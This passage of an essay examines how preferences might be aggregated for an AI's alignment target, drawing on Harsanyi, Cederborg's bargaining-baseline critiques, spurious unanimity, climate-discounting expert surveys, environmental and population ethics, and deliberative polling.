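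Groups that aim for unanimity may also pressure dissenters, and a veto does little to protect someone who is afraid to use it. The encyclopedia article *Majority Rule* describes unanimity as the ideal for collective action until about the sixteenth century, and says that groups sometimes achieved it by wearing dissenters down, shouting at them or threatening them.

### Adding up preferences

The Pareto principle applies only when nobody objects, so it may seem too weak to matter. But in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that it has strong consequences for choices under risk. He assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that society does too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If society must also be indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

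$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

Methods other than adding up utilities can override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a planner can give each of two people a utility of 40, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 100 while the other gets nothing. Each expects 50 from the coin toss, so both prefer it. A planner who judges every outcome by how the worse-off person does will choose 40 each against both their wishes, because someone gets nothing however the coin lands. A planner who adds up their utilities will choose the coin toss, because it gives a total of 100 rather than 80.

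Harsanyi's planner carries out any plan that raises the sum of people's utilities, however many people object. Following unanimous preferences therefore does not protect someone whose interests the others outweigh.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance before adding them. This can let one person outvote everyone else, even though it seems fair. If Bob thinks exactly one of $n$ options is acceptable and the others are equally worthless, rescaling puts his favourite about $\sqrt{n}$ units above the rest. An ordinary person thinks many options are nearly ideal and many are nearly the worst possible, so their gap between best and worst might be 2 units. Eight billion such people could lose 16 billion units between them, so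 Bob would outvote them all if there were more than about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ options. An AI choosing how to design its successor would have far more than that.

### A duel that both men want

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong when people don't. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. If a man thinks his chance of winning is $p$, the duel is worth

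$$p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$$

to him, so he wants to fight if $p$ is greater than five sixths. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects to gain 0.1 by fighting. Both prefer the duel, so the Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too. But their chances of winning can't both be 85%. One man will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, so the total will be −4 whoever wins, and there is no single forecast on which both would want to fight.

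Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He also describes a poor country with old traditions, where everyone wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some people expect the bridge to end a way of life they dislike and consider backward. The rest expect only a little more convenience, and they want the bridge because they think their way of life will survive it. An international organisation has offered to pay. Mongin argues that it should not treat this unanimity as a reason to build, because people's reasons for wanting the bridge contradict each other. He leaves open whether the organisation should build it, but it needs some other basis for deciding.

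One could object that people have a right to make their own mistakes, and that outsiders should respect a unanimous decision whatever the reasons for it. Mongin accepts something like this for democratic votes. He thinks spurious unanimity is a problem for the idea that the people should rule, but not a serious enough one to abandon it. He objects instead to inferring that something is better for society because everyone prefers it. An AI that acts on predicted preferences without holding a vote would have to rely on that inference.

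Spurious unanimity also creates a logical problem. Suppose society must have consistent probabilities and utilities of its own, and must follow every unanimous strict preference. Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that if individuals differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, society has to take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single person, which is a form of dictatorship. No solution exists at all under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also requires society to be indifferent when everyone is, and to side with those who have a strict preference when everyone else is indifferent.

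Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this result by applying the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted combinations of those of individuals. If society gives the duellists' forecasts equal weight, each has an even chance of winning. The duel is then worth −2 to each, and society prefers to call it off.

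Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test easier to apply. A unanimous preference counts only if there is a single forecast under which everyone would still hold it. They argue that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible forecasts suggest that someone is mistaken. The joint campaign against the epidemic passes this test, because both groups support it on the same odds. The duel fails, as does the promise that the Agrarians and the Urbanists made when each group gave its own society a 70% chance of being chosen by a commission over the other's.

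Even agreement on a probability can mislead if people agree only because each knows something that the others don't. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) discuss this problem, called complementary ignorance, in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. Mongin's essay contains an example. Suppose 1% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Each thinks the other almost certainly drew black, so each is 99% sure that exactly one ball was white, and they would gladly place a joint bet on it. They want the same thing and make the same forecast, but if they compared notes they would see that the bet was lost.

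### What shared facts would change

Most of these methods combine people's existing forecasts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the approach to people who hold a range of forecasts because they can't settle on one. Extrapolation would instead give everyone the same facts. If the duellists learned which of them was the better shot, the worse shot would back out. If the people in Mongin's poor country learned what the bridge would do to their way of life, one group or the other would turn against it.

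Agreement that rests on contradictory forecasts should therefore disappear under extrapolation. Disagreement can disappear too, as it would if Clara learned that a plant in the valley cures a disease. The table covers the simplest case, where an action has two possible results.

| | People make the same forecast | People make contradictory forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| They want the same result | They agree now and would still agree | They disagree now but would come to agree |
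| They want opposite results | They disagree now and would still disagree | They may agree now but would come to disagree |

Present agreement on an action is therefore weak evidence that extrapolated people would agree on it, unless we also know what results people now expect from it. If a survey asked only whether people wanted the bridge, it would find complete support, but we would learn almost nothing about what they would want if they knew more. We would learn much more by asking what they thought the bridge would do and whether they would still want it if they were wrong.

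### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

Agreeing on the facts doesn't help when people want terrible things for one another. If people's delegates bargain in a parliament like Bostrom's, the deals they will accept depend on what they assume will happen if bargaining fails (the negotiation baseline). In Bostrom's original proposal, each delegate then has a random chance of becoming dictator. This gives majorities a reason to compromise with minorities, whose delegates might become dictator.

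Cederborg pointed out that it also rewards people for wanting to do harm. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else if they could. The other 99% value that hell at −100, value a world without anything good or bad in it at 0, and value the best possible future at 1. Suppose too that any of the 99% would create that best future as dictator. The baseline is then worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1 = -0.01$$

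to the 99%. They would accept any deal worth more than that, including one worth 0, in which the 1% use all the universe's resources as they like and merely promise not to create a hell. A group of one person in a hundred could take the entire future in return for doing no harm.

The size of the concession depends on how much harm the 1% want to do.

| How the 99% value the outcome that the 1% want | Least that the 99% would accept |
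|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |

These numbers are only illustrations. A smaller group needs a worse threat, so if one person in a million wanted to create a hell, the others would have to think it about a million times as bad as the best future was good. The calculation also favors the baseline by assuming that the 99% all want the same future. If many of them would create worlds that the others disliked, the baseline would be worth even less. An AI that could read the extrapolated volitions of the 1% would detect a bluff, but they don't have to be bluffing, because they really would prefer the hell.

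Cederborg thinks people missed the problem because Bostrom designed the parliament to help one person who is unsure which ethical theory is right. Such a person is unlikely to take seriously a theory whose aim is to make other theories suffer. But among billions of people, some are certain to want others to suffer, including those who think heretics deserve eternal torture.

In a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's point was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that ordinary humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

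### Other baselines and personal vetoes

One repair would keep the random dictator but let delegates vote only for actions that leave everyone better off. Cederborg replies that this would leave the delegates with no options, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does will be worse for someone, and so will doing nothing. But if the baseline is that the AI does nothing, then doing nothing leaves nobody worse off, so at least that option remains. The repair would still amount to a unanimity rule for all of humanity, so the AI would do very little.

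Another fix is to let the majority win if bargaining fails. A tiny group could then no longer extract concessions by refusing to agree, but a majority that agreed about everything would have no reason to bargain. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people mildly want to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. In ordinary politics, they would drop the idea rather than risk a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk, so even a mild wish would be enough for them to go ahead.

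A third possibility is to use the real default, in which the AI does nothing. Nobody would then gain bargaining power by wanting a hell they couldn't create on their own, but people who don't mind the default would gain a lot of it. Suppose humanity will die out without the AI's help. Most people value extinction at 0, and a small sect doesn't care whether it happens. If the sect has a veto, it can demand almost everything for its consent, because everyone else would accept any future worth even slightly more than 0.

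All of these baselines give bargaining power to whoever has least to fear if talks fail. A baseline that gave each person an equal share of resources, and prevented them from using it against others, would avoid the worst cases. With 1% of the resources and no way to hurt others, the would-be creators of hell would have little to bargain with. But someone would have to decide what counts as using resources against others, and whether that includes creating new people to make them suffer.

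Cederborg prefers to give each person meaningful influence over the AI's goals for that person. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it but agrees with him about everything else. An AI that did what the group wants would change Dave, while one that gave him this influence would leave him alone. Cederborg argues that an AI without this feature couldn't be safe, though having it wouldn't guarantee safety.

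A personal veto of this kind obstructs other people much less than a general one, because Dave can't stop the AI from curing their diseases or demand payment for letting it do so. But the boundary between personal choices and choices that affect others is hard to draw. If stopping the epidemic requires vaccinating everyone, a person who refuses the vaccine is making a choice about their neighbours' health as well as their own body.

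Personal vetoes can even conflict with the Pareto principle, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One is a prude who would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man, who is more easily corrupted, enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good, and would least like it to go unread. If each decides about his own reading, the prude won't read the book and the other man will. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it. A planner has to override either their right to decide for themselves or their unanimous preference.

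### Where near-unanimity is worth its price

Permanence alone doesn't justify a high threshold, although permanent decisions seem to call for the most agreement. Suppose the Urbanists want to turn the country into cities for good. As before, that is worth 100 to each Urbanist and 20 to each Agrarian, while leaving the decision open at even odds is worth 60 to everyone. Deciding now therefore leaves each Urbanist 40 better off and each Agrarian 40 worse off. If we simply add up gains and losses, a bare majority of Urbanists is enough to justify it.

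The case for requiring more depends on what people would gain by waiting. Suppose waiting is worth an extra $v$ to everyone, because they could discover mistakes or find a better arrangement. Deciding now would then give each Urbanist only $40 - v$ and cost each Agrarian $40 + v$. The total favours deciding now only if the Urbanists' share of the population is greater than

$$\frac{40 + v}{80}.$$

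If $v$ is 20, they need 75% of the population, and if it is 36, they need 95%. When people still have a lot to learn, near-unanimity makes sense for a permanent choice. Once they have little left to learn, the same calculation no longer supports letting a small minority block the others forever.

Someone who distrusts adding up gains and losses can still defend a high threshold, because a decision that could kill, enslave or permanently disempower people may do them harm that no benefit to others can justify or compensate. Buchanan and Tullock's argument also supports a high threshold for such decisions, since the external costs would be enormous. A critic can answer that a general veto is a poor way to prevent such harm, because it would also let people block measures that barely affect them, and a personal veto or a short list of rights would protect the victims more directly. Yudkowsky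 would reply that whoever wrote the list would probably get some of it wrong.

Emergencies usually call for a lower threshold of support, because inaction may kill people who never consented to it. If a campaign against an epidemic benefits each supporter by 20 units and harms each opponent by 5, the total benefit exceeds the total harm whenever more than a fifth of people support it. Requiring near-unanimity would let a few people block the campaign and leave everyone else exposed to the epidemic. But people who want more power have a reason to call their plans emergency measures, and a low threshold makes those plans easier to pass.

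In the hardest cases, acting and waiting could both do permanent harm. A group might then use one threshold for starting a measure and a higher one for making it permanent. For example, two thirds of people could approve emergency powers that would lapse after a year unless two thirds voted to renew them. Making the powers permanent would require 95% to agree. This protects the minority only if it can still block a renewal after the majority has held the powers for a year.

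## Evidence from judgements about policy

A rule that requires 95% agreement will block very little if people with different values usually recommend the same thing, and nearly everything if they don't. We can't learn which is more common from invented groups such as the Agrarians and the Urbanists. Some researchers have compared what real people value with the policies they recommend, and others have worked out what rival moral theories imply for a real decision. The most detailed surveys come from climate economics, where experts have to decide how much weight to give the distant future.

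### The price of waiting

Economists express that decision as a social discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year that people have to wait for it. At a rate $r$, a benefit $B$ that arrives in $t$ years is worth

$$\frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

today. Suppose a sea wall would prevent a million dollars of flood damage in 100 years' time. The table shows the most that a government should pay for it now.

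| Discount rate | Value of the wall today (dollars) | Who recommended the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | The lowest answer in a 2014 survey of economists |
| 1.4% | 249,000 | Nicholas Stern |
| 2% | 138,000 | The median answer in the survey |
| 4.5% | 12,300 | William Nordhaus |
| 10% | 73 | The highest answer in the survey |

Stern led a review of climate economics for the British government, and Nordhaus later won a Nobel prize for his models of climate policy. Stern thought that ethics should set the discount rate, while Nordhaus thought that it should reflect actual returns on investments. The wall is worth 20 times as much at Stern's rate, so Stern wanted much faster cuts in emissions. Their disagreement over values, and over whether values should set the rate at all, led them to recommend different policies.

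Many governments build their rate from a formula named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $\delta$, the rate of pure time preference, is how much less a person's well-being counts for each year later that they live. $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. Stern gave later people almost equal weight ($\delta = 0.1\%$), set $\eta$ at 1 and expected growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%.

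### Two professions and one number

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, wanted to know whether other experts disagreed as much as Stern and Nordhaus, and about what. They identified 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and 185 of them (30%) gave numerical answers. The researchers asked for the three inputs to Ramsey's formula, a forecast of interest rates, and how much weight governments should give to justice between generations relative to market returns. They also asked each expert to recommend a discount rate for projects lasting more than a century, and to give the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

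The economists disagreed about the ethics. Their most common value for $\delta$ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%. Their values for $\eta$ ranged from 0 to 5. They also recommended very different discount rates, but 77% were comfortable with 2%, and 92% with some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's rate was acceptable to 58% and Nordhaus's to 31%.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers for their 2022 working paper, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. They found only 46 philosophers with expertise in discounting, of whom 29 replied and 15 gave at least one number.

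| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Median pure time preference ($\delta$) | 0.5% | 0% |
| Median $\eta$ | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Average weight on justice between generations | 62% | 79% |
| Median recommended rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Comfortable with 2% | 77% | All but one |

The philosophers objected more strongly to favouring people because they live earlier, which lowers the rate. They also tended to give a slightly higher $\eta$, which raises it, because money does less good for later generations if those generations are richer. For a typical economist, Nesje and colleagues used $\delta = 0.5\%$ and $\eta = 1$, and for a typical philosopher $\delta = 0.075\%$ and $\eta = 1.25$. Ramsey's formula gives both of them the same rate if

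$$0.5 + g = 0.075 + 1.25g,$$

which is true when growth is 1.7% a year. That happens to be the average growth rate that the economists forecast. At other growth rates the two would disagree.

| Growth per year | Rate from the economist's values | Rate from the philosopher's values |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| −1% | −0.5% | −1.2% |

Nesje and colleagues also ran both sets of values through an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In both cases, warming under the best policy was about 1.4°C at the end of the century, and the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 was a little over 200 dollars. The typical economist and the typical philosopher would therefore choose nearly the same climate policy. But the model uses the same forecasts of growth and climate damage for both, so the result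 doesn't show that they would agree if growth had stopped.

The economist and the philosopher could agree on what to pay for a sea wall and still disagree about other policies in the world as it is, such as how much to spend on preventing human extinction. Growth affects how much good a dollar does, but the weight on a person's well-being depends only on $\delta$. The economist gives someone living in a thousand years less than 1% of the weight of someone alive today, while the philosopher gives that person 47%.

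This is a real but limited disagreement about the far future. The experts differed over how much later generations count, but nobody asked them what kind of lasting world those generations should live in, so an Agrarian and an Urbanist could both choose a $\delta$ of zero.

### What the agreement on 2% leaves out

An expert who is comfortable recommending 2% may not think it is the best rate, or even better than the one a government already uses. The acceptable ranges therefore show which rates experts don't object to, more than which rates they would all consider an improvement. Even by this standard the economists weren't unanimous, since the lowest rate some would accept was above the highest rate others would accept. The interval from 1% to 3% also leaves room for substantial disagreement, because the sea wall is worth 370,000 dollars at 1% and 52,000 dollars at 3%.

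The questionnaire offered few options, and people who must all choose a value on the same scale will tend to look closer together than they would if each could design a policy. Respondents were told that an international organisation needed single values, but in their comments 20 economists brought up rates that fall over time. One philosopher wanted no time preference for wrongful harm to future generations, and another wanted different rates for natural assets and for money. Nine philosophers suggested alternatives to discounting, such as an index of whether a policy sustains the environment.

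The result leaves out the philosophers who refused to pick a point. Only 15 of the 29 who replied gave any numbers, so at most 14 of the 29 said they would accept 2%. The journal version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), has a more cautious title and warns that the apparent agreement hides important differences. The result resembles an incompletely theorized agreement, except that many of the philosophers declined to join it.

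Professional norms might also explain some of the agreement. Under Ramsey's formula, an expert whose $\delta$ is one percentage point higher would recommend a rate one point higher, other things being equal. Drupp and colleagues found a difference of only about a third of a point. Many experts gave good reasons for departing from the formula, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of unspoiled nature. But some may have moved towards a figure that their colleagues consider respectable. Half the philosophers recommended exactly the interest rate they had forecast two questions earlier, compared with 27% of the economists. This is odd, because the philosophers put more weight on justice. All the philosophers had published on discounting, so the sample probably left out many who think the whole approach is misguided.

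The mean recommended rate was 2.27% in both professions, but matching averages can hide disagreement among the members of each group. Two committees could both average 2% even if half the members of each wanted 0% and the other half wanted 4%. Economists based in Europe recommended 1.9% on average, and the other economists recommended 2.6%. The data also imply that someone who gave full weight to market returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than someone who gave full weight to justice.

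The low response rate is less of a worry, because Drupp and colleagues later contacted a random selection of economists who hadn't replied, and the median recommendation of those who answered was also 2%. The agreement seems real, but it is among specialists, about a rate they find tolerable. Politicians have not settled on a rate. The US government adopted 2% as its standard rate for judging regulations in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to guidance from 2003 that used 3% and 7%. According to Nesje and colleagues, raising the rate from 3% to 7% cuts the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide to a seventh.

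### Valuing nature for its own sake

Environmental philosophers have long disagreed about whether nature matters apart from its value to people. Minteer's *Introduction to Nature in Common* recounts a test that Richard Routley proposed in 1973 to separate the two sides, in which the last man on Earth decides to destroy every living thing he can before he dies. Someone who cares about nature only for the sake of human beings will struggle to explain what is wrong with this, since nobody will be left to miss what he destroyed.

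Bryan Norton argued in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991) that such disputes make little difference to policy. His convergence hypothesis, as he restated it in *Convergence and Contextualism* (1997), holds that someone who takes account of the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a consistent and reasonable defender of nature for its own sake can also accept. Nobody can predict everything people will need from nature over the coming centuries, so the safest way to provide for those needs is to keep whole ecosystems healthy, which is also what the defender of nature wants.

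A small example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. A town can keep a wetland or replace it with an airport worth 50. The wetland is worth $U$ to people because it cleans their water and prevents floods. Clara counts only these benefits. Dev counts them too, but adds 40 for the wetland's own sake. If $U$ is 60, both keep the wetland. If engineers then build a cheap plant that cleans the water, and $U$ falls to 20, Clara will choose the airport and Dev won't. They disagree whenever

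$$10 < U < 50.$$

So Norton's hypothesis is most likely to be true while people depend heavily on nature and have no substitute for it. Routley's last man is an extreme case in which $U$ has fallen to zero.

Minteer and Robert Manning tested the hypothesis in *Convergence in environmental values* (2000) by surveying people in Vermont about their environmental ethics and their views on managing national forests. They concluded that the results supported a general version of Norton's claim. A public forest is a favourable case for the hypothesis, because the same forest can supply walks, timber and wildlife. Respondents can also value nature both for its own sake and for people's, so a survey may include few people whose values really conflict. Minteer and Manning asked about present management, so their survey couldn't show whether people would still agree if they no longer needed the forest.

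The policies people support may not come from their stated principles. Minteer, Corley and Manning, in *Environmental Ethics Beyond Principle?*, criticise philosophers who deduce specific policies from one general principle, such as a duty to promote nature's intrinsic value. If members of the public don't reason that way, it isn't surprising that people with different principles favour the same forest policy. Their agreement might then not survive extrapolation.

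Several philosophers denied that the policies match. In *Contextualism and Norton’s Convergence Hypothesis* (1995), Brian Steverson argued that Norton's way of making policy doesn't establish the convergence he claims. Norton decides what to protect according to circumstances, so he can't promise to save every species. Someone who thinks that all species have intrinsic value might refuse to let any go extinct. Norton can set aside that demand because his hypothesis covers only "reasonable" defenders of nature. But if a view counts as reasonable only when its supporters accept the policy, the hypothesis is true by definition.

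Stenmark (2002), in *The Relevance of Environmental Ethical Theories for Policy Making*, pointed out that people who value nature for its own sake also disagree with one another. Biocentrists care about individual living things and ecocentrists about whole ecosystems, so they set different goals for policy. For example, if deer are eating the last of a rare plant, an ecocentrist may want to shoot some of the deer and a biocentrist may object. Rolston (2009), in *Converging versus reconstituting environmental ethics*, accused Norton of repeatedly enlarging what counts as a human interest until it includes nearly everything his opponents want. If Rolston is right, the two sides agree on policy partly because one has adopted much of the other's outlook, and their agreement is weaker evidence about people whose values really do diverge.

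Katie McShane accepted the hypothesis for the sake of argument but replied that motives would still matter, because people acting on one of the two theories might carry out the same policies more effectively than people acting on the other. Norton answered that he had nothing against studying people's feelings about nature.

Norton's hypothesis is about which policies each side can accept. Even if it is true, it does not show that both sides would consider the same action best, and it may not even show that there is an action both would consider an improvement.

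### How many people there should be

Moral theories can also differ on how many people the future should contain. Total utilitarians judge a world by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarians by the average. On the total view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids it, but can imply that adding a few people in agony is better than adding many people with modestly good lives, if the second group would lower the average more. Followers of the two theories could therefore want very different long-run futures.

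The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has suggested that the choice between theories of population ethics, such as the total and average views, will make a great difference to climate policy. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, reply that it may make none. In their graph, as countries eliminate more of their emissions, the value of the outcome rises more and more steeply on the total view and levels off on the average view. Value is highest on both views when emissions reach zero, so the best action would be the same.

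The graph shows that such agreement is possible, but Arrhenius and colleagues drew it as an illustration, not from data. The same point is best on both views partly because the scale ends there. If people could also remove old emissions from the air, the best stopping point might differ between the views. As Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge, the views also differ on second-best options. Suppose a politician can pass a health reform by settling for a 95% cut in emissions. The smaller cut is a small loss on the average view and a large one on the total view, so the deal could be worth taking on the average view but not on the total view.

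Animals are another exception they mention. A change in climate may affect the number of animals much more than how well each one lives. If a forest grows and the number of birds doubles, bird welfare doubles on the total view but may not change on the average view.

Arrhenius and colleagues also give a more technical reply, which concerns Arrhenius's earlier proof that no way of ranking populations can satisfy a short list of very plausible conditions, one of which is avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof allows populations of any size, but no policy could ever produce more people than there are atoms in the universe (about $10^{80}$). Theories that differ only about populations larger than that will agree on every real decision. This reply does not resolve the dispute between the total and average views, because they disagree about populations of ordinary size.

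Numerical models of climate policy give mixed results. Economists usually expect later generations to be richer, so someone who strongly dislikes inequality between generations has a reason to let them pay for climate policy. But *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) found that a stronger aversion to inequality gives less weight to ordinary damage in a rich future and more weight to a disaster that makes people poor. People with very weak and very strong aversion would therefore both want immediate action, while people in between would want less. At those extremes, how much someone valued a large population made almost no difference. However, their earlier paper, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020), compared policies that changed the risk of early extinction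 and found that the preferred policy depended on both aversion to inequality and the value placed on a large population. A preference for large populations favoured the most ambitious policy.

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (2017), used DICE to compare the total and average views. When they replaced the United Nations' low population forecast with its high one, their estimate of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 rose by 85% on the total view and by 5% on the average view. A carbon tax of 100 dollars would therefore rise to 185 dollars on the total view and 105 dollars on the average view. Both views favour a lower peak temperature if there will be more people, so their supporters would agree that a larger population calls for stricter policy but disagree about how much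 stricter it should be.

They are more likely to come apart over policies that change the size of the population. Arrhenius and colleagues imagine a programme that educates young women in poor countries. The women live better lives and choose to have fewer children, which also slows climate change. The average view supports this because average well-being rises. The total view counts the children who are never born as a loss, but it can still support the programme if a safer climate allows more people to live later. Suppose there would be a billion fewer good lives this century, and the programme lowers the chance of extinction by $p$. If $N$ people would otherwise live after this century, and we ignore the improvement in each life, the total view supports the programme only if

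$$pN > 1 \text{ billion}.$$

The programme has to reduce the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point if there would be 100 billion future people, and by more than ten points if there would be 10 billion. Arrhenius and colleagues assume that the gain in later lives is large enough. Scovronick and colleagues found that slower population growth would make climate policy cheaper on both views, but that whether it would make people better off overall depended on which view was right.

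## Evidence from deliberation, and how to test the claim directly

The climate experts stated their values and recommendations only once, whereas extrapolation concerns how people's answers would change if they knew more and thought longer. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can give ordinary people good information, let them discuss it, and compare their opinions before and after.

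### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, called America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to deliberate, and then ask the same questions again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the participants with a control group of 844 voters who answered the same questions but received no briefing and held no organised discussions.

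The participants read arguments for and against 47 proposals, in briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked. They talked in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody asked them to reach a joint decision. At the end they privately rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

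On 26 of the proposals, most Republicans started on one side and most Democrats on the other, with at least 15% of each party at the far end of its side of the scale. The parties moved closer together on 22 of these. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%, and Democratic support rose from 66% to 88%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support fell from 15% to 5%. The control group's opinions barely changed.

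The overall change was smaller than these examples suggest. Averaged over the 26 polarised proposals, the gap between the two parties' mean ratings fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew from 4.6 to 5.0. Among the 21 less polarised proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. The people who had chosen 0 or 10 moderated on all 26. They could move in only one direction, but they also moved significantly more than similar people in the control group.

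Some of the moderation wore off. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants ultimately went back to their old views. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Siu and Bradburn found that participants still voted differently from the control group about a year later, a difference they attribute to greater political engagement.

The poll's questions were about policies, not the kind of society people ultimately wanted. Democrats who turned against the more expensive proposals often mentioned the national debt, which suggests that they had learned about the costs and still wanted much the same things. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information can remove some disagreements about action, but much weaker evidence about people whose long-run values differ.

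### Groups of like-minded people

Discussion can also drive people apart. Sunstein, who wrote about incompletely theorized agreements, has described a "law of group polarization", in which group members tend to adopt a more extreme version of what most of them already thought. Fishkin and colleagues summarise the two causes he gives, which are that members hear more arguments for the already popular side and that they adjust their opinions as they compare themselves with each other.

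In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group was made up entirely of people from either Boulder, a left-leaning city, or Colorado Springs, a conservative one. After the discussions, the Boulder groups had moved left and the Colorado Springs groups had moved right, even in their anonymous answers, and views within each group had become more alike.

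The deliberative poll avoided these conditions by mixing the parties, balancing the arguments and keeping the final answers private. The two results are therefore compatible, but they complicate extrapolation. Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would wish if they had "grown up further together". The values of the Agrarians and the Urbanists might converge if they grew up in mixed company and diverge if each group grew up among its own members. Someone has to decide which version to extrapolate, and a religious community that wants to reflect by itself could reasonably object to the mixed version.

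### Agreeing on what a choice is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, distinguish three things that people can agree on: which values should guide a decision, what effects a policy will have, and what to do. These correspond roughly to the values $V_i$, the probabilities $P$ and the ranking of actions by $Q_i$. Extrapolated people agree on the effects by assumption, so the question is whether they can agree on what to do without agreeing on values.

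Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a weaker kind of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. People reach it if they accept that the values they dispute are legitimate, that the beliefs they dispute are credible, or that they are choosing among the same options. One of their examples is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. Some people wanted to keep it open because they thought the local community needed it. Someone who wanted to close the road to protect the forest could still accept that the residents' need was a legitimate reason to keep it open.

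Dryzek and Niemeyer are wary of evidence that people with different principles agree in practice. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that ethicists who disagree about the foundations of morality often agree about practical issues. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that he was mainly discussing ethicists in Western societies, whose differences are trivial compared with some of the world's deeper divisions. The same objection applies to the economists and philosophers who found a 2% discount rate acceptable.

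One form of meta-consensus can be measured. Suppose a third of a town ranks coal power first, then gas, then wind. Another third ranks gas first, then wind, then coal, and the rest rank wind first, then coal, then gas. Majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal, so whatever the town chooses, most people would rather have something else. This can't happen if everyone orders the options along the same line, such as from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, and likes each option less the farther it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

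In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues examined how participants in nine deliberative polls ranked options on 13 issues. For each issue, they found the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same ordering of the options along a line. That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points after deliberation. It rose by 14 points on issues that the public had rarely discussed, and hardly changed on prominent ones such as the future of the British monarchy. On those prominent issues, it rose among participants who knew the most at the end and fell among those who knew the least.

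Participants didn't generally come to want the same thing, though. Agreement on a first choice fell on nine of the 13 issues. In New Haven, Connecticut, people discussed whether neighbouring towns should share their property-tax revenue, with options ranging from full local control to compulsory sharing. After the discussion, the share of rankings that fitted a single line rose from 52% to 80%, but the chance that two random participants had the same favourite went from 32% to 31%.

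Ordering the options along a shared line helps a group that votes, because the favorite of the person in the middle will beat every other option head-to-head. It helps less when everyone has to agree. If the town already uses coal and a third of the residents like coal best, gas may win the vote without being an improvement for everyone.
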